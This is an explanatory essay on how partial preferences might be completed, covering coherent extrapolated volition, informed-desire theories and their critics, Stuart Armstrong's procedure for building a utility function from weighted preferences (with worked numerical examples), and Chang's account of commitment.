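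Michael Smith's version (1994) makes the strongest assumption. On his view, people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to, and all fully rational agents would agree about what to do in any given circumstances. If they would not agree, there are no such reasons. Other versions require much less. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no relevant false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine the options accurately.

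### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, extended the approach to humanity. He wanted a goal to give a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world, and did not think its programmers should simply write in their own moral views. The AI would instead work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed.

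The condition about being the people we wish we were covers more than ignorance. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred of Steve. He believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, he would be horrified by the plan and give it up, so Yudkowsky would not count killing Steve as something Fred really wants.

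Yudkowsky did not assume that extrapolation always gives a clear answer. He suggested three provisional measures of how it can fall short:

- Spread is the extent to which the extrapolated preference is unpredictable. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, for reasons nobody can compute in advance.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone might not want the banana if they got it, but complain if they didn't.
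- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they could not understand it at all.

Further extrapolation can reduce or increase spread. A person who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia after becoming a nicer person. But a single uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect millions of later choices.

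Where people's extrapolated wishes diverged, Yudkowsky's AI would leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down safely rather than guess. Coherence would depend on how strongly people held a preference as well as how many held it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

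The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Under the same rule, the AI could use extrapolation to warn the job-seeker against one of the jobs without ranking the others.

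Yudkowsky revised part of this within two days of writing it and left both versions in the essay. He worried that if people had to compromise even on the rules for compromising, they might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt. He therefore stopped treating the rules linking influence to agreement as necessary to the starting procedure, which only had to work well enough to determine what people thought should replace it.

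He later restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. The entry describes the goal as too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that performs limited tasks. If extrapolated wishes disagree about pizza toppings, it recommends that the AI leave toppings alone. If they seem to agree about nothing, not even avoiding extinction, it concludes that the programmers have probably defined extrapolation badly.

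In a note added to the entry in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to the "random dictator" lottery, one of the disagreement points proposed for bargaining between moral theories. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to have a future 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If any other dictator would bring about a good future, the lottery gives the other 99% an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Because this is negative, they would gain by letting the 1% control all resources in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to use the lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

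None of these rules is designed to rank every pair of options. Where improved versions of people disagree, the proposal mostly preserves the gap.

### Does information fill the gaps?

New information can fill some gaps. If the job-seeker visits P's employer and finds the hours are much shorter than advertised, P's second score might rise from 2 to 8. The unanimity ordering would then put P above Q and R, and the job-seeker could rank P first without deciding how much evenings matter.

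But if the scores in the table already reflect everything there is to know about the jobs, further facts will not help. Unlike Fred, who has a settled aim and lacks only a fact about how to achieve it, the job-seeker has two aims and no settled way to trade one against the other. If such hard cases involve parity or vagueness, the gap in the job-seeker's preferences would remain even if they were fully informed and understood it perfectly.

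A defender can reply that Sidgwick's forecast is emotional as well as intellectual. Someone who vividly imagines a year of long days may find they care more about their evenings than they thought. This often happens, and it is the best reason to expect that better conditions would leave fewer gaps. However, the extra weight they give their evenings is a reaction to the facts and not one of the facts, so two equally informed people, or two versions of the same person, could react differently.

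Information can also create gaps. Suppose the job-seeker learns that the lower-paid contract for P-minus excludes weekend calls, so that P-minus scores 9 and 3. P still scores 10 and 2, so each job is now better on one utility. The new fact has removed the job-seeker's only settled preference among the four jobs.

An improved version of the person may also not keep the actual person's settled preferences, in which case its ranking revises their ordering instead of completing it. We could use the improved version only to fill the gaps and keep the person's existing preferences, but the two sets of preferences may be inconsistent. With the new scores for P-minus, an improved version who gives the first utility 46% of the weight scores P-minus at 5.76, Q at 5.70 and P at 5.68, and so ranks P-minus above Q and Q above P. Adding these two comparisons to the old preference for P over P-minus creates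 a strict cycle, which has no completion.

Such a mixture would also be hard to justify. If ignorance is a reason to distrust the person's indecision between P and Q, it is equally a reason to distrust a preference for P over P-minus formed in the same ignorance.

### When the order of experiences matters

Even a person who eventually learns everything has to learn it in some order, and the order may affect what they end up preferring. For example, an extrapolation could take the job-seeker through a year of absorbing work with long hours and a year of dull work with free evenings, in either order.

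If the absorbing work comes first, they develop skills and ambitions that make the second year feel empty, and they end up giving the first utility 70% of the weight. If the free evenings come first, they join a choir and make close friends, then resent the long hours that keep them away, and end up giving the first utility 30%. The final scores, using the original table, are as follows.

| Job | Absorbing work first | Free evenings first |
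|---|---|---|
| P | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| P-minus | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Q | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| R | 4 | 4 |

One path gives the ranking P, P-minus, Q, R and the other gives Q, P, R, P-minus. Both versions of the person have had both experiences and know the same facts about the jobs. Neither has made a mistake the other could point out. So requiring the person to be fully informed doesn't determine whether P or Q comes first.

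The obvious response is to keep only the comparisons that are the same on both paths: P above P-minus, and both P and Q above R. This adds two comparisons to the original ordering and gives the person a reason to drop R. But the ordering is still partial, because P remains unranked against Q, and P-minus remains unranked against both Q and R.

Each path supplies a new admissible utility, so considering more paths can only remove comparisons from the shared ordering. For this person, extrapolation has narrowed the weight on the first utility to between 30% and 70%, and anyone who wants a complete ranking still has to choose a weight within that range.

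Averaging the final weights has the same problem as averaging admissible utilities, because the result depends on which paths we list. The final weights on these two paths average 50%, which puts P first. If we add a third path, on which the person starts with free evenings but stays longer and again ends at 30%, the average falls to about 43% and Q comes first.

A contributor to the forum discussion *CEV* suggests reversing the steps and constructing humanity's shared wishes before extrapolating them, because agreement gets harder the further one extrapolates. The job-seeker would then choose how to weight the two utilities before the imagined experiences instead of after them. That may reduce disagreement, but it gives no reason to choose one weighting over another.

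The paths might converge if we extended them. After enough years of alternating between the two kinds of work, it might stop mattering which one the person tried first. If nearly every reasonable path ended with the same ranking, idealised extrapolation would have found something that averaging and bargaining cannot find. This may happen for some comparisons, but we have no general reason to expect it for all of them. Early experiences determine which friends a person makes and which skills they learn, and these can shape what they value for the rest of their life.

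Yudkowsky's later work on Arbital accounts for a similar problem. It considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help them would be to explain the cycle and ask what they now want. If their answer varies wildly with the exact explanation, Arbital recommends a simpler method, such as finding which topping they would pick if offered all three at once, or letting them choose. These methods do not rely on finding the one answer that reflection would produce.

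### Can one adviser hold every experience?

Treating the improved self as an authority raises other problems. David Velleman argued in 1988, in reply to Brandt, that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how they picture them. The job-seeker could think of P's hours as sixty a week, imagine sixty separate hours at a desk, or picture the dinners they would miss. All three could be accurate, but they might motivate the person to different degrees. A person could therefore be "fully and vividly informed" in more than one state of mind.

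Sobel argued in 1994 that some experiences exclude others. To compare every first kiss a person might have had, an adviser would need to know what each would have been like. But after the first few, the adviser could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone. The same difficulty arises in choosing a first career, because an adviser who has lived through forty careers can no longer experience one as a beginner would.

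We might let the adviser forget each experience before having the next, then recover all the memories at the end. Each experience would then be fresh when it happened, but the comparison might still be inaccurate, because the adviser would remember a first kiss as one of many, while the actual person would have only one.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a way of life takes particular traits and sensibilities. Someone who thrives on solitude and someone who needs company will notice different things about the same free evening. An adviser who could appreciate every option would therefore need a personality very unlike the job-seeker's. Rosati then asked why the job-seeker should defer to that adviser, even if the adviser had once been the job-seeker.

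These objections are strongest when the options are whole lives. They matter less for the four jobs, since an ordinary person can try both absorbing work and free evenings and remember both reasonably well. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire theories of well-being the most plausible available, despite his earlier criticism, though he acknowledged that serious objections remained.

Sobel also objected in 1994 that the adviser might find the actual person's life so limited, compared with the adviser's own, that they would recommend death. A reader commenting on Arbital suggests avoiding this by giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. Such an adviser would see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless, and could tell them how to improve their situation. This restriction helps, though "enough time and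 resources" could still allow an adviser very different from the actual person.

### Why idealise at all?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raised a more basic challenge to theories on which desires determine what is good for a person. Sobel explains it using Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries to make it more reliable, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct, and charging the batteries would not make the watch more reliable.

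Improving a person's desires would make sense if desires were evidence of what is independently good for them, but then the desires would not be what makes it good. If desires do make things good, Enoch thinks the natural ones to use are the person's actual desires. These give implausible results, since people often want things that turn out badly. Improved desires give better results, but Enoch considers the change ad hoc if that is the only reason for it.

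Lewis had looked to ordinary practice for a better reason to idealise. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they implicitly believe in an independent fact about value, even if that belief is false. He accepts that his objection does not work against someone who thinks our ordinary idea of value is confused and proposes replacing it with idealised desires.

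Sobel answers that an uninformed desire is often not for the option as it really is. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she cannot have. With correct beliefs, her desires would concern the marriage she could actually have.

He compares this with a careful ice-cream test. The tasters cleanse their palates between flavours and try them in different orders, so that toothpaste or the previous sample does not distort the taste. These conditions are meant to give the tasters an accurate impression of each flavour, and the organisers can set them up without knowing which flavour anyone likes best. The tasters' reactions then determine their favourites.

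Enoch did not accept this answer. His reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again points out that theorists who base value on people's responses usually privilege some of those responses rather than counting them all.

Sobel seems to be right about mistaken beliefs, and his explanation gives a good reason to correct what the job-seeker believes about P's hours before relying on their preferences. But once the job-seeker has an accurate picture of P and Q, any desire they have is already for the jobs as they really are. If they still have no preference between the two, a more accurate picture cannot provide one, and Sobel's explanation gives no reason to make them calmer, more consistent or more ambitious until they form one.

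Enoch's challenge also affects the three readings of a gap differently. If there is a hidden fact about which job is better for the person, their improved self is like a watch with charged batteries, and may be better evidence of that fact. If there is no such fact, the improved self has nothing to detect. Someone could still use its ranking to decide, but would then have to explain why they chose that version of the person.

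### Choosing the better conditions

That explanation is hard to give because so many improvements are possible. The improved job-seeker might be calm, empathetic, imaginative or consistent, and might reflect for a week or a thousand years. A calm person may care less about exciting work than an enthusiastic one, so choosing calm already favours Q. It is hard to defend that choice without first deciding how much exciting work matters, which is the question extrapolation was supposed to answer.

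Full information is the condition that depends least on anyone's values, since nobody can call it a mistake to know something. But it leaves open how to weigh what one knows. It may also require an extreme change in the person, because a mind that could hold every relevant fact would have to be far larger than a human one. Its reasons for recommending P might make no sense to the job-seeker, who then could not easily tell whether the recommendation still reflected their values.

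A more modest approach lets the person decide what counts as an improvement. Suppose the job-seeker wishes they cared less about work. This is a meta-preference, meaning a preference about their own preferences or about how to combine them. Following it lowers the weight on the first utility and favours Q. Yudkowsky includes something like this when he says extrapolation should use only the desires people want it to use.

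But meta-preferences can have gaps and conflicts too. The job-seeker might also wish they were more ambitious, and be unable to say which wish matters more. A meta-preference can be mistaken, for example if the person wants to care less about work only because a friend mocked them for it. Even a sincere, informed wish to care less about work does not obviously have more authority than the interest in work itself. A procedure can weigh meta-preferences alongside other preferences, as Stuart Armstrong's method does, rather than always giving them priority.

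Correcting the person's meta-preferences by asking which conditions their improved self would choose is circular, because we have to choose conditions before we can know who the improved self is. Requiring only that the conditions lead to a person who approves of them is too weak a test, because opposite orders of the same experiences can both pass. If the absorbing work comes first, the job-seeker may think that nobody can judge free evenings without knowing what real work is like. If the free evenings come first, they may think that starting with long hours would have corrupted their judgement.

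The companion entry, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, tries to exclude illegitimate influences by separating valid arguments from those that merely change someone's mind. The distinction is clear in its extreme example, a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks a person's brain, but less clear in ordinary life. Moving to a new town can change what someone values without giving them any argument, and most people would not call that brain hacking.

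The entry also addresses the worry that someone could change what is right by changing what people want. It does this by tying the result to the person's present state of mind. Suppose a pill would make someone want to kill people. Their extrapolation starts from who they are before taking it, so the pill does not make killing right. This rules out one way of manipulating the result, but the two paths in the job example start from the same present person and still reach different rankings.

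Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He was willing to accept this as long as the outcome was good. This attitude makes sense for someone trying to avoid a catastrophe, because many different outcomes would count as success. It is less useful to the job-seeker, who already has several acceptable options and wants to know which to take.

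### Staying close to the present self

Yudkowsky recommends much more caution when people extrapolate for each other. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. People are poor at predicting what others would want, and they have a strong tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's decision. Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as an exception that society already recognises.

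Staying this close avoids several of the objections. The adviser needs only a few extra facts and is still recognisably the same person. The actual person can also check the result by hearing the explanation and seeing whether they agree. A friend could use this method to tell the job-seeker that P's hours are shorter than advertised, but not to claim that the job-seeker would come to love P after ten years, if the job-seeker did not believe it.

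But short extrapolations fill fewer gaps. They correct mistakes about the options but usually don't resolve the conflicts that make a choice hard. Longer ones might resolve more of these conflicts, but different paths have more opportunity to diverge, and the person has less reason to accept the result. No length of extrapolation guarantees a complete ranking that the person would also recognise as their own.

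The job-seeker can sometimes replace the hypothetical experience with a real one, for example by spending a week at each firm before replying to the offers. The order of the visits might still influence their preference, so it would not show what every well-informed version of them would choose. But it would be a preference they actually had, and no one else would need to predict it or speak for them.

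## A worked procedure for turning partial preferences into a utility function

A week at each firm might give the job-seeker one new preference, but they would still have to combine it with everything else they want. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a detailed plan for doing this. He wanted an AI to build a single utility function, covering every situation, out of a person's many small and sometimes contradictory preferences. The plan has five steps:

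1. Find the comparisons that a person makes in their own thinking.
2. Add more by asking short hypothetical questions, and estimate how strong each preference is.
3. Group similar preferences and extend each group to all situations.
4. Combine them, giving stronger preferences more weight.
5. Adjust the weights to reflect the person's meta-preferences.

Armstrong doesn't think people already have utility functions. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said he wanted to construct one because a utility function is stable, whereas a less orderly set of goals might drift in a direction that nobody controls. He also thought that agents without a utility function lose value for no reason, which pushes them towards having one.

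The second reason is weaker than it looks, because an agent that compares whole plans can avoid dominated ones without completing its preferences. The first reason is stronger. If a powerful AI's goals will become complete anyway, its designers have good reason to choose how they are completed instead of leaving it to chance, although this doesn't tell them which completion to choose.

### Finding the preferences and their weights

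Armstrong uses "partial preference" to mean a comparison within a narrow mental model, with everything outside the model held fixed, rather than a partial ordering. In the interview he describes someone who is going to a film and would like to bring a friend. The person's model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and the rest of the universe makes no difference to it.

Armstrong uses people's mental models as evidence of their preferences because behaviour alone is not enough. In earlier work, he and a co-author proved that observing what someone does cannot reveal both what they want and how rationally they pursue it. For example, a person who accepts P may want P and be choosing well, or want Q and be choosing badly. Armstrong acknowledges that identifying preferences with mental models is his own assumption.

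People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment. Armstrong would find the rest with one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions about a new situation, without a long explanation that might change the person's values. For example, he could ask "Would you still hesitate over P if it came with a four-day week?", but he couldn't put the person through a simulated year in the job. This is extrapolation, but it goes only a small step towards the improved selves that Yudkowsky imagined.

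Even a one-step hypothetical can produce several answers. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin, at different times of day and in different words. The average answer is about 5.5, but the answers vary with the time of day and rise or fall when the question describes the violin as handmade. An AI could take the average, give extra weight to the evening answers because there are fewer of them, or decide that the person's morning self represents them best. Armstrong would let the person's meta-preferences guide that choice. He thinks that in practice an AI could ask only one or two questions before the questions changed the person's attitude, so it would have to estimate the other answers from wider patterns in how the person values things.

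A reader of the example asked why later answers should count as tainted, since people's opinions usually improve with more thought. This is a fair objection to relying only on first reactions, which Armstrong does to prevent the AI from steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Another reader asked whether the questions reveal preferences or force people to invent them, and he replied that they do a bit of both. Some of the comparisons used in the procedure are therefore preferences that the person formed only when asked.

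Each comparison gets a weight based on its strength. Armstrong would lower the weight of preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, even if the person felt certain about them. He would also remove factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they think it will make them happy and respected, the AI would keep the desires for happiness and respect but discourage the match if it would bring neither.

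### Combining five preferences

Armstrong's first rule for combining preferences was simple addition. For a preference of weight 1, the better option gains half a point, the worse one loses half a point, and all other options get nothing. In *Toy model piece #5*, he shows the problem with this rule using five preferences of weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E.

A wins two comparisons and gets 1 point. B wins three and loses one, so it also gets 1 point and ties with A, although the person prefers A to B. If the person also preferred B to some further option F, B would overtake A. Adding points also counts the same information twice. The preference for A over C already follows from A over B and B over C, but stating it separately increases the gap between A and C from 1 to 2.

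His replacement treats each weight as a stated distance. If the person prefers x to y with weight w, and neither option appears in any other comparison, the utility of x should be w higher than that of y. When the stated distances conflict, the rule chooses the utility function U that minimises an "energy", which for comparisons between two options is

the sum, over all stated preferences for x over y, of w × (w − (U(x) − U(y)))².

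This is a least-squares fit to the stated distances, in which stronger preferences count for more. Fixing B at 0 gives the results in the third column.

| Option | Simple addition | Energy-minimising rule | Same rule without "A over C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 | −1 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 | −1 |

The person has said directly that A is one unit better than C, and implied, through B, that A is two units better. The rule sets the gap between A and C at 4/3, a compromise, by shortening the steps from A to B and from B to C. D and E each appear in only one comparison, so they stay a full unit below B.

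As a result, C ranks above D, although nobody compared them. Simple addition puts D above C, and the energy-minimising rule ties them if we leave out "A over C". Adding the statement that C is worse than A therefore raises C's position. This makes sense if the weight of 1 is a real measurement, because the person is then saying that C is closer to A than the other comparisons implied. If the weight only records that the person answered yes, the order of C and D depends on which questions were asked.

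The rule can also reverse a preference that the person stated. Suppose they prefer A to B with a weight of 3, and prefer both A to C and B to C with a weight of 1. These preferences fit the ranking A, B, C. But the distances conflict, since A should be far above B and only slightly above C. The best fit is 18/7 for A, 2/7 for C and 0 for B, which puts C above B. The result is therefore not always a completion, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Anyone who trusts people to know which of two options they prefer, but not by how much, should hesitate to accept this.

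The rule does handle cycles well. If someone prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla, all equally strongly, it gives the three flavours the same utility. An alternative is to find the ranking that reverses the fewest stated preferences. Here that would keep two of the three, but someone would have to choose which one to reverse, and there is no known fast method for finding such a ranking for long lists. The energy-minimising rule only requires solving a set of linear equations.

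### Options that nobody has compared

Two options are linked if a series of stated comparisons, in either direction, connects them. A, B, C, D and E are all linked, so once we fix one option's utility, the rule determines the others. The rule doesn't determine how one class of linked options compares with another, so Armstrong shifts the classes until they all have the same average utility.

For the four jobs, the only stated comparison is P over P-minus, so Q and R each form a class with one member. If the preference has a weight of 1, P gets 1/2, P-minus gets −1/2, and Q and R get 0. Average rank gives the same order, with P first, Q and R tied, and P-minus last. P ranks above Q only because the list includes a worse version of P. If P's employer also offered a better-paid version, the three versions would get 1, 0 and −1, and the original P would tie with Q.

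A reader asked Armstrong in the comments on *Toy model piece #5* why the averages should be equal. He answered that nothing yet distinguishes the classes, and that the choice works well if we later add a preference that distinguishes them. This appeal to symmetry has the same weakness as before, because not knowing how two classes compare is not evidence that their averages are equal.

Another reader raised a more worrying problem with an earlier version of the method. Suppose someone has one preference among worlds where everybody's basic needs are met, and another among worlds of extreme poverty. Neither preference compares a good world with a bad one, so the method gives both groups the same average utility. Armstrong replied that the person would have a third preference, for meeting everyone's needs over extreme poverty, and that adding it would fix this. That reply works when the missing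 comparison is obvious, but it does not help with P and Q, because the job-seeker has no further preference to add.

The earlier version also allowed trivial copies of an option to change a ranking. A third reader added two copies of one world, each differing from the original by the position of a single atom, which made two unrelated worlds swap places. Armstrong responded by putting such tiny preferences in a separate group with a very low weight. This would stop an employer from raising R's position by advertising almost identical versions of it. But for the four jobs, it also means P's lead over Q is half the weight of the preference for P over P-minus. That weight measures how much the person cares about a difference in salary, which has nothing to do with Q.

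### A robot with odd preferences

Armstrong brought the steps together in *Full toy model for preference learning*, published in October 2019. He imagines a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to one in the egg bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the cube bin to the floor, and the floor to the egg bin, each with a weight of 12. With the floor at 0, the first preference implies a value of 10 for the cube bin and −10 for the egg bin, while the other two imply 12 and −12. The energy-minimising rule gives 10.46 and −10.46. The robot cares less about eggs, so each corresponding weight is 3 lower, and the rule gives 8.60 for an egg in the egg bin and −8.60 for one in the cube bin.

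The robot prefers a cube on the floor to a cube on the belt, but only with a weight of 2. Subtracting 3 to get the weight for eggs would make it negative, so Armstrong treats the preference between floor and belt as missing for eggs. The robot also dislikes any object moving one square to the right, including off the end of the belt and out of the room, so for eggs the places on the belt are linked to each other but not to the floor or the bins.

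| Position of a blue egg | Value under the rule | Value by common sense |
|---|---|---|
| First square of the belt | 2 | 0 |
| Second square | 1 | −1 |
| Third square | 0 | −2 |
| Fourth square | −1 | −3 |
| Carried out of the room | −2 | −4 |

The right-hand column gives the values Armstrong thinks common sense would suggest. The rule instead values an egg at the start of the belt more highly than one on the floor, although the robot has no such preference. Armstrong calls this odd and attributes it to setting the averages equal. In this model it has little effect on behaviour, because the robot can lift objects off the belt. The main effect is on the penalty for letting an object leave the room, which is 4.44 for a cube but only 2 for an egg.

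### Meta-preferences as weights

The robot also has meta-preferences, which change the weights of its other preferences. One, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The preferences about the belt have weights of 2 and 1, so this meta-preference reduces both to zero. That removes the odd values, but it also removes the robot's sensible preference not to lose objects. The robot would have kept the odd values if it had not happened to have a suitable meta-preference.

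A second meta-preference, with a weight of 1, is that the robot should care equally about cubes and eggs. It lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1. Applying the rule again then gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs. If this meta-preference had a weight of 1.5, the two results would be equal.

The job-seeker's wish to care less about work could operate in the same way. Suppose they prefer P to Q for its interesting work and Q to P for the time at home, each with a weight of 3, so the two jobs tie. If the wish has a weight of 1, it lowers the weight for interesting work to 2, and Q comes first. This effect is larger than in a simple weighted sum because the energy-minimising rule uses each weight twice, once as the size of the difference between two options and once as the importance of matching that difference. When two preferences rank the same options differently,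 their influence is therefore proportional to the squares of their weights, here 4 to 9 instead of 2 to 3. Armstrong defends this double use by arguing that people who only slightly prefer something usually don't mind much if they don't get it. That seems true of most everyday preferences, but it is less clear why one unit of a wish about one's character should cancel one unit of interest in one's work.

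Some meta-preferences are about the procedure itself. The robot's answers vary with the wording of the questions, and it might want the procedure to reduce each weight by the standard deviation of its answers. The weights would then be 9 for cubes and 8.40 for eggs. Armstrong combines this result with the previous one according to the strength of the meta-preference, but this requires a default weight for the standard procedure, which the designer has to supply because the robot's preferences don't contain it.

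Armstrong also includes identity preferences, which concern what kind of person, or robot, one is. He often combines these differently from other preferences, because adding them up can sacrifice one completely. Suppose one of two robots says beforehand that it doesn't matter which of them sorts an object, but once work begins, it cares about keeping up with the other. Its utility is then roughly the smaller of twice its own score and the sum of both scores. If it has 3 points and the other has 5, another point of its own adds 2 to its utility, and another point for the other robot adds nothing. Once it is ahead, a point for either adds 1.

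The robot's forecast of its own preferences was therefore wrong. Armstrong's procedure can correct the forecast if the robot has a meta-preference for using its future preferences. Otherwise, a default determines which version of the preferences is used. He does not assume that the better-informed version always takes priority.

The robot is a weak test of the whole plan. Armstrong made up its preferences because he could not find a suitable machine-learning system, and he assumed that an algorithm would group similar questions and recognise which differences were noise. A reader of *Full toy model for preference learning* commented that people struggle to use one scale consistently for values of very different sizes, and may not realise it. Since the energy-minimising rule depends on those sizes, such errors could change the ranking even if the person got the direction of every comparison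 right.

### Extending preferences to unfamiliar things

Later in the same model, purple cubes and purple eggs appear on the belt. Armstrong describes three ways to extend the robot's preferences:

- ignore purple objects;
- treat a purple cube as partly a red cube, with a proportionally smaller reward for putting it in the cube bin;
- use the two spare bins for intermediate objects, one for purple cubes and the other for purple eggs.

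All three fit the robot's past preferences about red cubes and blue eggs. Armstrong says the choice among them will depend on how the learning algorithm generalises, the designer's defaults or the robot's meta-preferences. The job-seeker could face a similar choice over a job with long hours worked from home, because their past preferences may not settle whether those hours count as time at home.

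A purple icosahedron is harder still. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, and it is fairly round but has flat faces and sharp edges. For this robot, sharp edges are the most important feature after colour, so it treats the object as closer to a cube. Armstrong notes that another robot might treat it as closer to an egg.

Finally, objects arrive that resemble neither. Some change shape, and some are alive. The robot can press a button to stop them coming. If it still has its preferences about the belt, it might press the button out of caution, because an object that counts as partly a cube would bring a penalty on leaving the room. The meta-preference simplified the familiar cases by removing those preferences, but without them the robot has no reason to press the button.

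Wei Dai thought Armstrong had passed over this problem too quickly in his original plan. Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to all possible universes. Wei Dai replied that he values positive conscious experiences but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. People try to answer such questions by doing philosophy, and he suggested that we would need to understand how philosophy works before we could teach an AI to do it.

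Armstrong placed the difficulty at an earlier stage of the plan, where the AI has to work out what the symbols in a person's mind refer to. He proposed using the associations between concepts to solve it. For example, people who want "natural" products often assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas can be applied where "natural" no longer has a clear meaning. But he agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. Moving the problem to another stage does not make it easier, and associations do not obviously tell us which physical systems are conscious.

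Armstrong's later work concentrated on this part of the problem. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls extending concepts to new situations the "very center" of AI alignment. Recognising a car painted a slightly different colour is a trivial case. At the other extreme, a person's whole picture of the world may change, and he says it can then be really unclear what to do.

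### Does the result have to be a utility function?

Some readers liked the plan but doubted that it should end in a utility function. One gave the example of wanting a robot to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. Corrigibility is a feature of how the robot makes decisions, whereas Armstrong's utility function scores states of the world and of the person. We would have to translate the preference for corrigibility into a preference over states and then rely on the robot to translate it back, with a chance of error each time. Armstrong told Wei Dai that it might not be necessary to complete partial preferences before combining them.

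Others reject the aim of constructing a utility function. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues from impossibility theorems in ethics that a general AI should not have one, because some objectives are independent and cannot be reduced to one another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also question the starting point, denying that preferences adequately represent what people value. On that view, Armstrong's procedure could miss something important even if it combined every preference perfectly.

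Armstrong defends his method mainly by saying that he is trying to lose as little as possible. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he contrasts it with reflective equilibrium, in which people refine their preferences until these fit together and meet their own standards. Very simple preferences or complete indifference can easily pass that test. If many different people would end up with the same refined values, he takes this as a sign that the process has discarded much of what made them different. He would accept a messier result that preserved more of those differences.

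One reader pointed out that once designers have chosen a model of a person and a way of learning from it, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the answer against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of constructing the utility function rather than learning it. A constructed function can still be better or worse, for instance if it leaves out a strong preference or rests on a false belief.

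He aims instead for an adequate result that avoids disaster. The procedure leaves many choices open, including how to group preferences, which scale to use and how much power to give meta-preferences. He only hopes these choices will not matter much, because the procedure includes all of a person's preferences, even very general ones. If combining someone's views on pain and autonomy seemed to recommend killing everyone, their strong preference against killing everyone would count against that result.

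This is a plausible reason to expect different versions of the procedure to agree about catastrophes, provided that the AI understands the general preferences and gives them enough weight. It doesn't imply that they will agree about ordinary choices. The two combining rules Armstrong tried on his five preferences disagree about C and D. Either order may be adequate for his purposes, but a person who has to choose between C and D would get opposite advice.

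## Who has the authority to choose a completion

When two reasonable methods lead to opposite recommendations, someone has to choose between them, and knowing how to compute a ranking doesn't give anyone the authority to do so. The job-seeker is the natural person to decide, but they may have delegated the decision, may share it with a partner, or may rely on software whose designers fixed the trade-offs before the offers arrived.

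### The person

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that people have a special power to settle hard cases. Some of a person's reasons are given by facts about the options or by the person's desires, and others come from the person's own will. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, the person can commit to a feature of one of them and so create a new reason to choose it. A job-seeker who commits to work that is absorbing may then have most reason to take P.

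The given reasons limit this power. The job-seeker cannot make P-minus preferable to P by committing to it, because the given reasons already favour P. Chang thinks this limit lets her view avoid a problem faced by philosophers who hold that all practical reasons come from the will, who struggle to explain why nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder.

A person can make a commitment of this kind without anyone else knowing and undo it a moment later, so it is not a promise. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, adds that people can commit without consciously deciding to, as when someone finds after a few years that all their long-term plans involve the same partner. Reasons do not have to compel the commitment, since it can be equally rational to make it or not.

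A commitment usually settles fewer comparisons than a completion does. Suppose committing to absorbing work gives extra weight to the first utility. P ranks above Q once that weight passes 6/13, but P-minus ranks above Q only past 7/13. Someone could sincerely commit to absorbing work, take P, and still not know whether they would have taken it at the lower salary. To get a complete ranking, they would have to commit to an exact weight, which few people could honestly do.

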